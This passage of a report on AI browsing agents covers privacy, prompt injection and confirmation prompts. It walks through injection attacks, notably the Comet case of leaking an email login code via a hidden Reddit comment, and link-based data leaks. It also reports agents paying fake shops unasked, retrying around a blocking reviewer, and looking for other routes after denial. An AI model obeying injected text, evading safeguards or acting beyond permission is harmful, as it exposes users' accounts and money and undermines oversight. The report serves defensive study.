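| The rash and preferred times, in the request | Provider | No |
| Other appointments in the calendar | Provider | No, connecting the calendar gives access beforehand |
| Searches and clicks | Provider, the sites visited and possibly their trackers | At most, permission to visit each site |
| Clinic password | Clinic, through the remote browser | No, but the user enters it personally |
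| Test results and past visits shown on the clinic's site | Provider | No |
| Date of birth and insurance number | Provider and clinic | Yes, before the agent types them |
| Partner's name and phone number as emergency contact | Provider and clinic | Only if the request mentions them |
| Chosen slot and reason for the visit | Provider and clinic | Yes, before the booking |
| Chat, browsing history and screenshots | Provider, and its staff in some cases | No, the user has to delete them |
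| Cookie that keeps the clinic session open | Remote browser, which sends it back to the clinic | No, the user has to sign out or clear it |

The confirmations cover most of what the clinic learns from the form but hardly anything the AI provider learns, because the provider's model has to read the date of birth before the agent can request permission to type it. The clinic would have received most of this information even if the patient had booked without an agent, but the provider would not have.

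The user can limit how much personal information the provider receives, mostly by acting before the task starts. They could name two free afternoons instead of connecting the calendar, or choose a clinic that takes bookings without a login. If the form requires an insurance number, giving it to the agent at the start makes the agent less likely to search other documents for it.

The partner's phone number is a harder case because the partner has never used the agent and nobody asks for their permission. The user may approve sharing the number without thinking much about it, since clinics often ask for an emergency contact.

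## How can a web page turn the agent against its user?

Whoever writes the text on a web page can try to give the agent new instructions, so a hostile page can do more damage than an agent that overshares by mistake, as it might by giving a clinic the partner's phone number. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's content as one long input and has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey.

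If a chatbot can only summarise text, a malicious web page will usually just cause it to give a wrong answer. A browsing agent can also click, type and open addresses, and in a logged-in session it does all this as the user. In a post about protecting its Atlas browser, OpenAI explained that attackers can target the agent without having to fool the person or find a flaw in the browser software.

### Why the separation between sites fails

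The same-origin policy restricts websites' scripts but not users, who can read an email in one tab and describe it on a forum in another. A browsing agent can likewise read the forum, open the mailbox and return to the forum with what it found, and the browser sends the mailbox's cookie as usual. The forum's text can therefore influence what happens in the mailbox even though no code crosses between the sites.

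Trail of Bits, a security firm, exploited this gap in several AI browsers and describes the attacks in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It didn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. The paper explains the attacks as combinations of things an agent normally does. If an agent only reads outside text, an attacker can plant false information in its answer. If it can also contact outside servers, the attacker can collect whatever is in the chat. If it can read logged-in sites too, the attacker can collect the user's private data from those sites.

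How much an attacker can reach depends on where the agent runs. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) point out that an extension in the user's own browser may inherit the user's active sessions and permission to use the camera, and that even a separate browser on the user's computer may have access to local files.

Shapira and colleagues attacked four agents, including Operator, by planting text in web pages. They disguised the text as helpful advice about the user's task instead of openly telling the agent to abandon it, and they reported success rates of 80% to 100% for nine kinds of harm, such as leaking passwords and posting in the user's name. They assumed that nobody was supervising the agent, so their figures don't show how many attacks a user would have stopped.

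### The Comet case

In August 2025, Brave published a working attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. Brave was developing its own browsing agent, so it had a commercial interest in how the two products compared, but it described the flaw in enough detail for others to judge the claim.

Chaikin and Sahib explained in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed part of a web page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. In their demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion in which one comment contained hidden instructions. Comet followed them without further input from the user. It looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, and read the code in the user's Gmail. It then posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, which gave the attacker enough to take over the Perplexity account.

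The attacker didn't need to break into Reddit or Gmail because the browser was already logged in to both. Gmail showed it an email, and Reddit accepted its comment. Chaikin and Sahib called protections such as the same-origin policy "effectively useless" in this situation.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. On 13 August the attack appeared to be blocked, and Brave published its report a week later. After further tests, Brave added that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. This is Brave's account, but it is plausible that the flaw was hard to fix, because blocking one attack doesn't teach a model to separate instructions from content.

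By November 2025, Perplexity and researchers at Purdue University had built a collection of 14,719 harmless and hostile pages to study attack detection. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection and scores detectors on F1, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The smallest ready-made detector scored 35%, GPT-5 about 85%, and the team's own specially trained model 90.4%, though that model had the advantage of training on similar pages.

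To make the collection realistic, the researchers used 100,000 anonymised and redacted samples of content a commercial browsing agent had retrieved for its users. The better detector therefore depended partly on data from people's browsing.

### How often did the agents of 2025 resist?

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios with hostile instructions that had fooled earlier versions of its model. The model followed the instructions in 62% of the scenarios without mitigations, in 47% when OpenAI only added warnings to its prompt, and in 23% in its final form. OpenAI chose these scenarios because they had worked before, so the 23% figure doesn't measure how often Operator would have failed on ordinary hostile pages. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

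Operator also had a separate monitor that checked the screen and paused the task if it suspected an injection. It caught that remaining case. In a test with 77 injection attempts, it caught all but one, a recall of 99%. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If each task took 50 screens and false alarms were spread at random, about 15% of tasks would have paused unnecessarily.

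The monitor's recall was only 79% until testers discovered new attacks, and OpenAI raised it to 99% within a day. A provider can repair a monitor quickly, but the earlier version had missed about a fifth of the attempts, and an attacker who finds a new method can use it until the provider learns of it.

ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, resisted 95% of distracting or hostile instructions that OpenAI had collected from expert testers. It resisted fewer attempts to steal data. According to OpenAI, it resisted 78% of attacks on information already in the conversation and 67% of attacks that required it to fetch the information first. It did worse on both tests than a version of Operator based on the o3 model, which had resisted 80% and 75%.

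These scores covered the model alone, without monitors or confirmations. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch, so that an attack couldn't extract facts saved from earlier chats.

### Results from 2026

Newer models resist these attacks much better, but the success rate for a single attempt can understate the risk because attackers can try again. A very strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The reported 63% suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

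An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting in which the agent works. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical screen without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat.

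Anthropic published a broader comparison in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, using a test that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. The test contains 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use, in which a successful attack would steal data, destroy files or spend money. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models.

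| Model | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison, and its models did best. But outside organisations helped design the test, and Anthropic ran Claude without extra safeguards, while the rival models may have had some. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is also large: a single attempt against Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than a series of 15 attempts against Opus 5.

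Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios for browsing agents, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With Opus 4.5, an automated attacker had succeeded in 7.6% of its attempts on Anthropic's browser extension with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. In that test, Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment and let it combine techniques known to work.

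Zero in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it doesn't prove the problem is solved. Anthropic warns in the same system card that fixed collections of known attacks can create false confidence. It also reports a coding test in which an attacker that had practised on the same 40 scenarios got 200 attempts at each. At least one attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 13 scenarios without safeguards and in four with them. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get so much practice against their exact target.

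However, an attacker can put the same text in front of many agents. In the Gray Swan test, a single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate held for a comment on a popular page, the attack would succeed about 20 times for every 10,000 agents that read it. Each user's risk would be small, but the attack could still be worth the effort.

OpenAI's own figures are harder to apply to browsing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a score of 0.963 for resistance to injection, compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4 and 0.649 for GPT-5.1. But the test covers only known attacks through connectors, the links between ChatGPT and services such as Google Drive. In August 2026, OpenAI added injection results for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, while attacks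 through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A browsing agent mainly faces attacks through tools and outside content.

Google had published no injection test results for its Gemini 3 models when VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in mid-2026. Chrome has safeguards, but without published results outsiders can't compare them with Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The Gray Swan test included Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic cautions that Gemini's result isn't comparable, because the competition that produced the attacks had used that model as a target.

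Independent researchers continued to find ways to compromise AI agents. In June 2026, the company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to bypass their guardrails (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, within ten days.

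In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues examined defences more systematically in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They placed pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up looked like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again, but its button led to a fake login page, a permission request or a download. The screenshot didn't show where the button led.

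Without any defence, agents running a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed the attacker's goal in about nine of ten runs. An automated attacker then had up to ten rounds to adapt each pop-up to a particular defence. About 92% of the adapted attacks succeeded, averaged over all the defences. With SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, the success rate against one type of agent rose from 15.9% for the original attacks to 80.6% for the adapted ones.

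These results show that a test with fixed attacks can badly overstate how well a defence works. We can't infer from them how Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 would cope, because a much weaker model did the browsing. Retraining another detector on the hostile pop-ups reduced successful attacks to zero, but the detector then raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, depending on the type of agent, so it would stop the agent more often than most people would tolerate.

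Evidence from 2026 indicates that the best models are much harder to hijack than those of 2025, but nobody has shown that a determined attacker can't succeed. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Confirmations therefore still have a role when the model fails.

### What can a confirmation stop?

If Comet had asked for approval before every consequential action, it would still have followed the hidden instructions, opened the account page and read the login code, because reading a page changes nothing outside the browser. But it would have paused before posting on Reddit. A user who had asked for a summary would have seen a request to publish their email address and a login code, and would probably have refused. Chaikin and Sahib recommended this kind of check, such as always asking right before the agent sends an email.

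A confirmation works well here because the attack ends in a visible action that has nothing to do with the task.

An attacker who only wants data can avoid such a visible action. A web address can carry information, and the server that receives the request can record the whole address. If injected text gets the agent to put a line from an email into an address and open it, that line is sent to the server. The agent hasn't bought, sent or deleted anything in the usual sense, so a rule that requires confirmation only for those actions doesn't apply.

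Trail of Bits demonstrated such leaks, including one that began with a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked the agent to summarise their Instagram page, it collected contact names or pieces of other messages and sent them to the attacker. Limiting the agent to approved sites didn't fully prevent leaks, because data could also escape through search queries and the lookups a computer makes to find a site.

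By default, the cloud browser prompts the user for approval before it opens each new website. This offers some protection because the user can refuse before the data leaves. But someone comparing shoe shops expects to see unfamiliar names and may approve a hostile site.

Injection can also do harm without a final step for the user to approve. Trail of Bits got an agent to recommend a company that didn't exist. A shop could similarly try to make its shoes the agent's first choice. The confirmation would then show the correct size and price, even though injected text had caused the recommendation. Trail of Bits also got an agent to log the user in to an attacker's account, where the user might later enter private information, believing the account to be their own.

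Another weakness is that the confirmation often depends on the model under attack. OpenAI trains its models to ask for confirmation and includes the rules for asking in their instructions, according to the GPT-5.5 system card. Hostile text could therefore stop the model from asking by making it act as if the user had already agreed. A separate check on each action reduces this risk. In some products, Anthropic scans incoming content and also uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

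A user who reads a confirmation request can completely stop an attack that relies on a false purchase or message, but an attack that leaks data through a link may never trigger a confirmation. OpenAI's description of confirmations as "speed bumps" therefore understates their protection in the first case and overstates it in the second. Attackers can choose either route, and in 2025 ChatGPT agent's model was least resistant to data theft.

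### A same-origin policy for agents

Trail of Bits proposes a limit that doesn't rely on the user noticing anything. The software would keep a list of every site whose content has entered the chat. While the list is empty, the agent can open any address. Once the list contains one site, the agent can contact only that site. If the list contains two or more, the agent can't contact any site, because nobody can tell which one influenced the model's next step.

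This rule would have stopped the Comet attack as soon as the agent tried to leave Reddit, and it would block most leaks through links. But it would also rule out much of what people want from a browsing agent. After reading one shoe shop's page, the agent couldn't open a second shop to compare prices or fetch a security code from the user's mailbox. To allow these tasks, the user or the provider would have to make exceptions, each of which would reopen a path between two sites.

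## Does the agent ask when it should?

A rule strict enough to stop most leaks would also stop an agent from comparing two shoe shops, so providers rely on the agent to ask before it takes a consequential action. Confirmation recall measures how reliably it asks. If an agent takes 100 actions that require confirmation and asks before 94 of them, its recall is 94%.

OpenAI has published such scores for ten models since January 2025. The general scores have stayed between about 91% and 94%, and the scores for payments between 98% and 100%. OpenAI ran these tests itself. Tests by outsiders have found other companies' agents less consistent.

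### How a model learns to ask

OpenAI at first taught its models when to ask by training them on examples. When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, it trained the model further on data meant to teach it the boundaries for confirmations and refusals. Because the model learns the rule in training, the provider has to retrain it to change the rule.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, to follow written confirmation policies instead of training a single policy into the model as it had before, according to the company's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI's platform policy covers high-risk actions, and a developer who builds a product on the model can add another policy. In ChatGPT, OpenAI puts the policy in the system message, the text a model receives before the conversation begins.

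OpenAI can now change the rule as soon as it finds a problem. A developer can make the agent ask more often in a hospital and less often on a test site with fake data. The same design could let users set stricter rules for themselves. OpenAI didn't offer this when it launched GPT-5.4, but users of dots can now do it.

*Morae* (2025), a study of agents that pause to let users choose, reprints a written policy from a third-party collection of prompts. The policy instructs a browser agent to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not to ask before adding items to a cart. The model still has to interpret which step is final. If a user wants to cancel three appointments and then email a colleague, "the final step" could mean the email alone or each of the four actions.

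*When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of how often agents should ask for confirmation, describes asking only at the end as the dominant practice among systems of the time. If an agent plans to ask only once and fails to do so, the user loses their only chance to object.

### Software that forces a pause

If a model decides for itself when to ask for confirmation, the same error that leads it to take a wrong action can also keep it from asking. For example, if it misreads a "Buy now" button as a link to the product page, it will click without asking because it has classified the click as harmless.

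Software outside the model can catch some of these cases by intercepting each action before it reaches the browser and holding risky ones until the user answers. But risky actions can be hard to recognise because button labels vary across websites, so some systems use a second model to identify them.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which a model called the action guard receives the proposed action and the history of the task. The guard is instructed to require approval if the action could be hard to undo, compromise privacy or affect other people. Examples in the instructions are submitting a form, sending an email, making a purchase and typing potentially sensitive information. The guard in *WebGuard* (2025) rates how severe an action's effects would be. Logging out, changing the language and adding an item to a cart count as low severity.

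A guard can misjudge an action too, but a risky action gets through only if both the agent and the guard miss it. If each independently missed 6% of risky actions, both would miss about 0.4% of them. In practice that rate would probably be higher, because both models read the same page and would make some of the same mistakes.

Anthropic combines the two approaches in its computer-use tool for developers. Classifiers scan screenshots for signs of prompt injection and, if they detect any, steer the model to ask the user to confirm before its next action. Developers can ask Anthropic to switch this off, for example if their product runs with nobody present to answer.

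When an action is blocked, the agent may still try to carry it out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of Auto-review, a feature of the company's coding agent in which a second model blocks commands it considers unsafe. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a poorly configured setup. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a refusal. A browser guard could have similar gaps, for instance if it checked clicks on the order button but ignored the Enter key.

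Software can also ask the agent itself whether to proceed. *SEAM* (2026) replayed agents' runs up to the review page, just before the final submission, then either let the agent continue or first made it answer "submit" or "stop". Asking reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points and completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

The result depended on where the agent had read the warning sign. When the sign was on the review page, agents answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks, and harmful submissions fell by 17 to 27 percentage points. When the agent had read it several steps earlier in an email, it answered "stop" only 2% to 14% of the time, and the question had almost no effect on harmful submissions.

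This experiment suggests that an agent may fail to ask because it treats a checkout as routine, even if it read ten pages earlier that, for example, the shoes it is buying can't be returned. The experiment didn't measure confirmation recall, since no user took part.

### OpenAI's scores, from Operator to GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested the original Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and measured an average recall of 92%. It repeated the test on later models and, from 2026, used a new version of the test. The table covers results up to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

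| Model | Score published | General | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92%, later 90.8% | Not given | Not given |
| o3 Operator | May 2025 | 94%, later 92.1% | 100% | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | 91% | 99% | 99% |
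| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 93% | 100% | 99% |

Scores from 2025 and 2026 aren't directly comparable because OpenAI introduced what it called an improved version of the test with GPT-5.4. It reran two older models on the new version. The 2026 cards don't define their scores, which presumably still measure how often the model asks when it should.

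Two of the 2025 scores also changed after publication. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lists 90.8% for the original Operator, down from 92%, and 92.1% for o3 Operator, down from 94%, without explaining the changes. ChatGPT agent's 91.0% is three points below the score first published for o3 Operator but about one point below the revised score.

OpenAI also calls the 91.0% an underestimate because a large fraction of the failures were false negatives. This presumably means the agent had asked and the grading missed it. If half the failures were like this, the true recall would be about 95.5%. The same problem may have lowered the other models' scores.

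Small differences between the models may be due to chance, since a score of 92% on 607 tasks has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The table shows no sign that general recall improved much between early 2025 and mid-2026, although the models got far better at most other things. Grading errors or disagreement about which actions need approval could explain part of this.

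The agents missed few confirmations for payments. ChatGPT agent also asked every time before changing permissions, such as who can open a document in cloud storage, so its misses must have been mostly in less critical categories. A provider would prefer them there, but an action's category is only a rough guide to the harm it can do, because even an ordinary email can cause serious trouble if it goes to the wrong person.

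GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra scored 98% on asking for confirmation before payments, slightly below the 100% that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored. OpenAI doesn't give the number of payment tasks, so the difference could come down to one or two cases. If 98% is accurate, the agent would make one payment in 50 without asking.

### What does a recall of 94% mean in practice?

Suppose a user wants an agent to email ten people separately, and each email requires approval. At 94% recall, the agent has about a 54% chance (0.94^10) of asking about all ten, and therefore about a 46% chance of sending at least one without asking. The chance of sending at least one without asking falls to 18% at 98% recall and 1% at 99.9% recall.

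This assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful for ten similar emails. An agent that doesn't ask for approval of the first email probably won't ask about the others. In the extreme case, it would ask about all ten or none. The chance of a miss would then be only 6%, but in that case the agent would send all ten emails without approval.

A missed confirmation does harm only if the action is also wrong. If one action in 20 were seriously wrong, similar to the rate in OpenAI's early error test, and errors were unrelated to missed confirmations, about three actions in 1,000 would be seriously wrong and go ahead without confirmation. The number would be higher if the agent were more likely to skip confirmation when it had misunderstood the page.

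Recall also depends on which actions the policy covers. If the policy lets an agent open links without asking, leaking a line from an email by opening a link doesn't lower the agent's recall. An agent with perfect recall under a narrow policy may therefore protect its user less than one with 94% recall under a broad policy.

Real tasks can also differ from test tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives three reasons why safety tests can mislead: they may cover too few situations, they often use atypical prompts, and models sometimes detect a test and behave differently.

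The researchers looked at 13 cases in which some type of disallowed content became much more or less common after a new model's release. OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts had predicted the direction of the change in only seven. Replaying real conversations with the new model predicted it in 12. The study covered only chat, so we can't infer from it how far confirmation recall would shift in real use. Browsing tasks are also harder to replay, because the websites have to be reproduced as well as the conversation.

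Tests can also differ from real use in length. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI concluded that a useful test should match the length and mix of tasks in real deployment. *SEAM* found that agents disregarded something they had read earlier, a problem that a test starting one step before a purchase would miss.

### How much difference does the written policy make?

OpenAI tested this directly by placing GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-5.6 models in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions, but each could be finished safely. OpenAI counted how often something went wrong with and without the confirmation policy.

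| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types combined | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths, which suggests that a few paragraphs of instructions can greatly reduce them in a model that otherwise makes many. Astra made fewer to begin with, and the policy cut them by only about a third. It didn't reduce Astra's data exfiltration (sending data to someone who shouldn't have it).

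The test counted outcomes, so it doesn't show how the policy prevented the bad ones. The agent may have asked the user, or the instructions may have made it more careful in general.

Sol's recall for financial transactions was 98% in the confirmation test, yet even with the policy its unauthorised-transaction rate here was 7.4%. The figures don't contradict each other, because the two tests use different tasks and count different things. But a user who saw only the 98% would probably expect fewer unauthorised payments on difficult tasks than Sol made.

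According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take actions such as unauthorised transactions. The table supports this, but the difference is much smaller under the policy that users get by default. Sol's rate is more than five times Astra's without the policy and less than twice Astra's with it.

### Small tests of accidental data sharing

An agent can also fail to ask before it shares personal data. OpenAI claimed that confirmations remove most of the risk that Operator will leak private data by mistake. For o3 Operator, staff reviewed nine scenarios by hand and found "a low level of residual risk". OpenAI didn't report how many of the nine went wrong.

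OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks with a high risk of accidental data sharing. In all eight, the agent avoided mistakenly sharing the data without the user's confirmation.

Tests this small can reveal a frequent problem but can't rule out an occasional one. An agent that leaked data in 10% of such tasks would still pass all eight about 43% of the time, and one that leaked data in 31% would pass all eight about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1%, OpenAI would need about 300 tasks without a failure.

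These calculations treat the eight tasks as a random sample, but OpenAI chose them because they were risky, so the agent might do better on everyday tasks. It might also do worse on tasks that nobody thought to include, such as the one in which Ukani and colleagues found that it gave a shoe site the user's postcode.

The later test with Astra measured failure rates across a range of workplace tasks, so it is a better guide to difficult cases than a perfect score on eight tasks. With the policy in place, the rate of data exfiltration was 4.5%.

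### Guardio's fake shop

The best-known outside test of an agent that failed to ask for confirmation comes from Guardio, which sells protection against online scams. Guardio's *Scamlexity*, which The Hacker News (2025) covered in August, describes three experiments with Perplexity's Comet browser.

In its main test, Guardio used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt. The test assumed that the user had already reached the site through an advert, a spam email or a search result. The testers then told Comet, "Buy me an Apple Watch."

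Comet found the watch, put it in the cart and went to the checkout. It filled in the address and card details saved in the browser and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. The page contained no hidden instructions, and it had several signs that it wasn't Walmart's. Because the browser had stored the card, the user didn't have to take over and enter the number.

Comet didn't do this every time. In some runs it refused because the shop looked suspicious, and in others it asked the user to complete the checkout. The Hacker News wrote that Comet stopped "only occasionally", which makes pauses sound rarer than Guardio's account does. Guardio doesn't give the number of runs, so no one can calculate recall from the test.

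The experiment shows that a product available in 2025 sometimes paid a fraudulent shop without asking. It doesn't show how often that happened, and it isn't evidence about OpenAI's agents or the current version of Comet. Guardio also had a commercial reason to publicise the danger. Still, users can't easily predict what an agent will do when the same request sometimes leads it to refuse, sometimes to ask and sometimes to pay.

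Claude Computer Use was similarly inconsistent about asking before it shared data in the tests by Ukani and colleagues.

In Guardio's second experiment, Comet did involve the user, but this didn't help. The testers sent an email, supposedly from a manager at the bank Wells Fargo, with a link to a real phishing page. Comet opened the link, prompted the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form. Comet would pass a test that measured only whether the agent left the password to the user.

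The third experiment began with a fake message from a doctor's office about blood test results. The link led to a CAPTCHA, which Comet should have left to the user. Hidden text described it as a special version that an AI could solve, and Guardio reports that Comet acted on this text and clicked the button itself. The click downloaded a harmless file, but an attacker could have used a malicious one.

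### Does anyone measure needless questions?

An agent could reach 100% recall by asking before every click. To judge whether it asks at the right times, we also need to know how often it asks when it doesn't have to.

Even a low rate of needless questions can annoy users, because most steps are harmless. Suppose a task has 50 steps and only one requires confirmation. If the agent asks at that step and at 2% of the other 49, it will average about one unnecessary question per task, so roughly half of its questions will be unnecessary.

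OpenAI's card for o3 Operator gives a rate for needless refusals, which fell from 30% to 13%, but no rate for needless confirmations. OpenAI had already published a false-alarm rate for Operator's prompt injection monitor, so it could presumably measure needless confirmations similarly. *SEAM* reported how many harmful submissions its "submit" or "stop" question prevented and how many harmless tasks it disrupted.

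In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its tests for deceptive behaviour, having earlier found the habit in GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI may class needless questions as deceptive because asking for permission can be a way to avoid work the user has already requested. These tests used ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so they don't give a rate for agents on shopping or email sites.

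In a post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a programmer described a model that stopped to ask the user for confirmation when the action was only a screenshot. The model's request was separate from the safety checks that OpenAI's interface lists for a program to acknowledge. That list was empty, so the programmer didn't know how to let the task continue.

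Newer models may ask more often. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption. Many of these questions are ordinary ones about the task, but the guide also suggests instructions that developers can add to reduce "unnecessary approval pauses".

One of these instructions tells the model that it doesn't need permission for reversible tasks, or for anything the user has already authorised or the request strongly implies. This is sensible for a coding agent that would otherwise stop before every small edit. But the same wording could lead a shopping agent to make a purchase without asking first, because "Buy me an Apple Watch" strongly implies permission to buy one.

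OpenAI's platform policy for high-risk actions should make the agent ask before it pays, since the model is trained to put that policy above the developer's instructions. For actions that the policy doesn't cover, the wording of the developer's instructions may decide whether the agent asks. OpenAI's published scores come from tests under its own policy, so a developer who changes the wording would have to measure again how often the agent asks when it should.

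## Do people check what they approve?

Once an agent asks for approval, the outcome depends on the detection rate, the share of wrong actions that users notice and stop at that point. Together with confirmation recall, it sets a ceiling on what confirmations can achieve:

Share of errors stopped ≤ confirmation recall × detection rate

OpenAI's early figures for Operator show how much depends on the user. Take the 13 errors per 100 tasks and the recall of 92%, and suppose that all 13 errors involved actions that require confirmation:

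| Detection rate | Share of errors stopped | Errors left per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 1 |
| 98% | 90% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 69% | 4 |
| 50% | 46% | 7 |
| 25% | 23% | 10 |

To achieve the 90% reduction in risk that OpenAI claimed, users would have to stop about 98% of the wrong actions they saw. This figure is an illustration, because OpenAI measured errors and recall on different tasks and didn't publish a detection rate. But it suggests that better recall alone wouldn't help much. If users catch half of the errors they see, raising recall from 92% to 100% would stop only about half an error more per 100 tasks, while raising the detection rate to 75% instead would stop three more.

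The real share could be lower, because some errors involve actions that don't require confirmation. Denying permission may not stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, reports that agents then look for another way to finish the task.

### What people let through

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited US residents who didn't work in the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through an invented day that included emails, a calendar and a trip to the airport. This simulation is the study that comes closest to testing a shopping confirmation, but nobody spent real money, so it isn't direct evidence about how consumers check their own purchases.

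The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action after reading a plain description of it, including any amount of money, recipient or data involved. They approved about 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unrequested ones:

| Unrequested action | Approved by (of 34 people) |
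|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

The phone call raises the average a lot, and many people probably considered it harmless. The group approved 32% of the other unrequested actions. But about a third of the group approved each of the two purchases, even though the description included the price.

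Some participants may have noticed that they hadn't asked for insurance and decided they wanted it anyway. Yan counts this as a failure to block the agent, even though these participants noticed the addition. A $25 lounge pass is also easier to approve when the money isn't real, so people might stop more unwanted purchases in real life. On the other hand, more than a third of the requests were out of place, which gave participants an unusually good reason to stay alert. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

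In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested cases that are harder to judge. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In the paper's main example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

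One group of 20 saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the next action. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, or 55%, and 110 of 120 safe ones.

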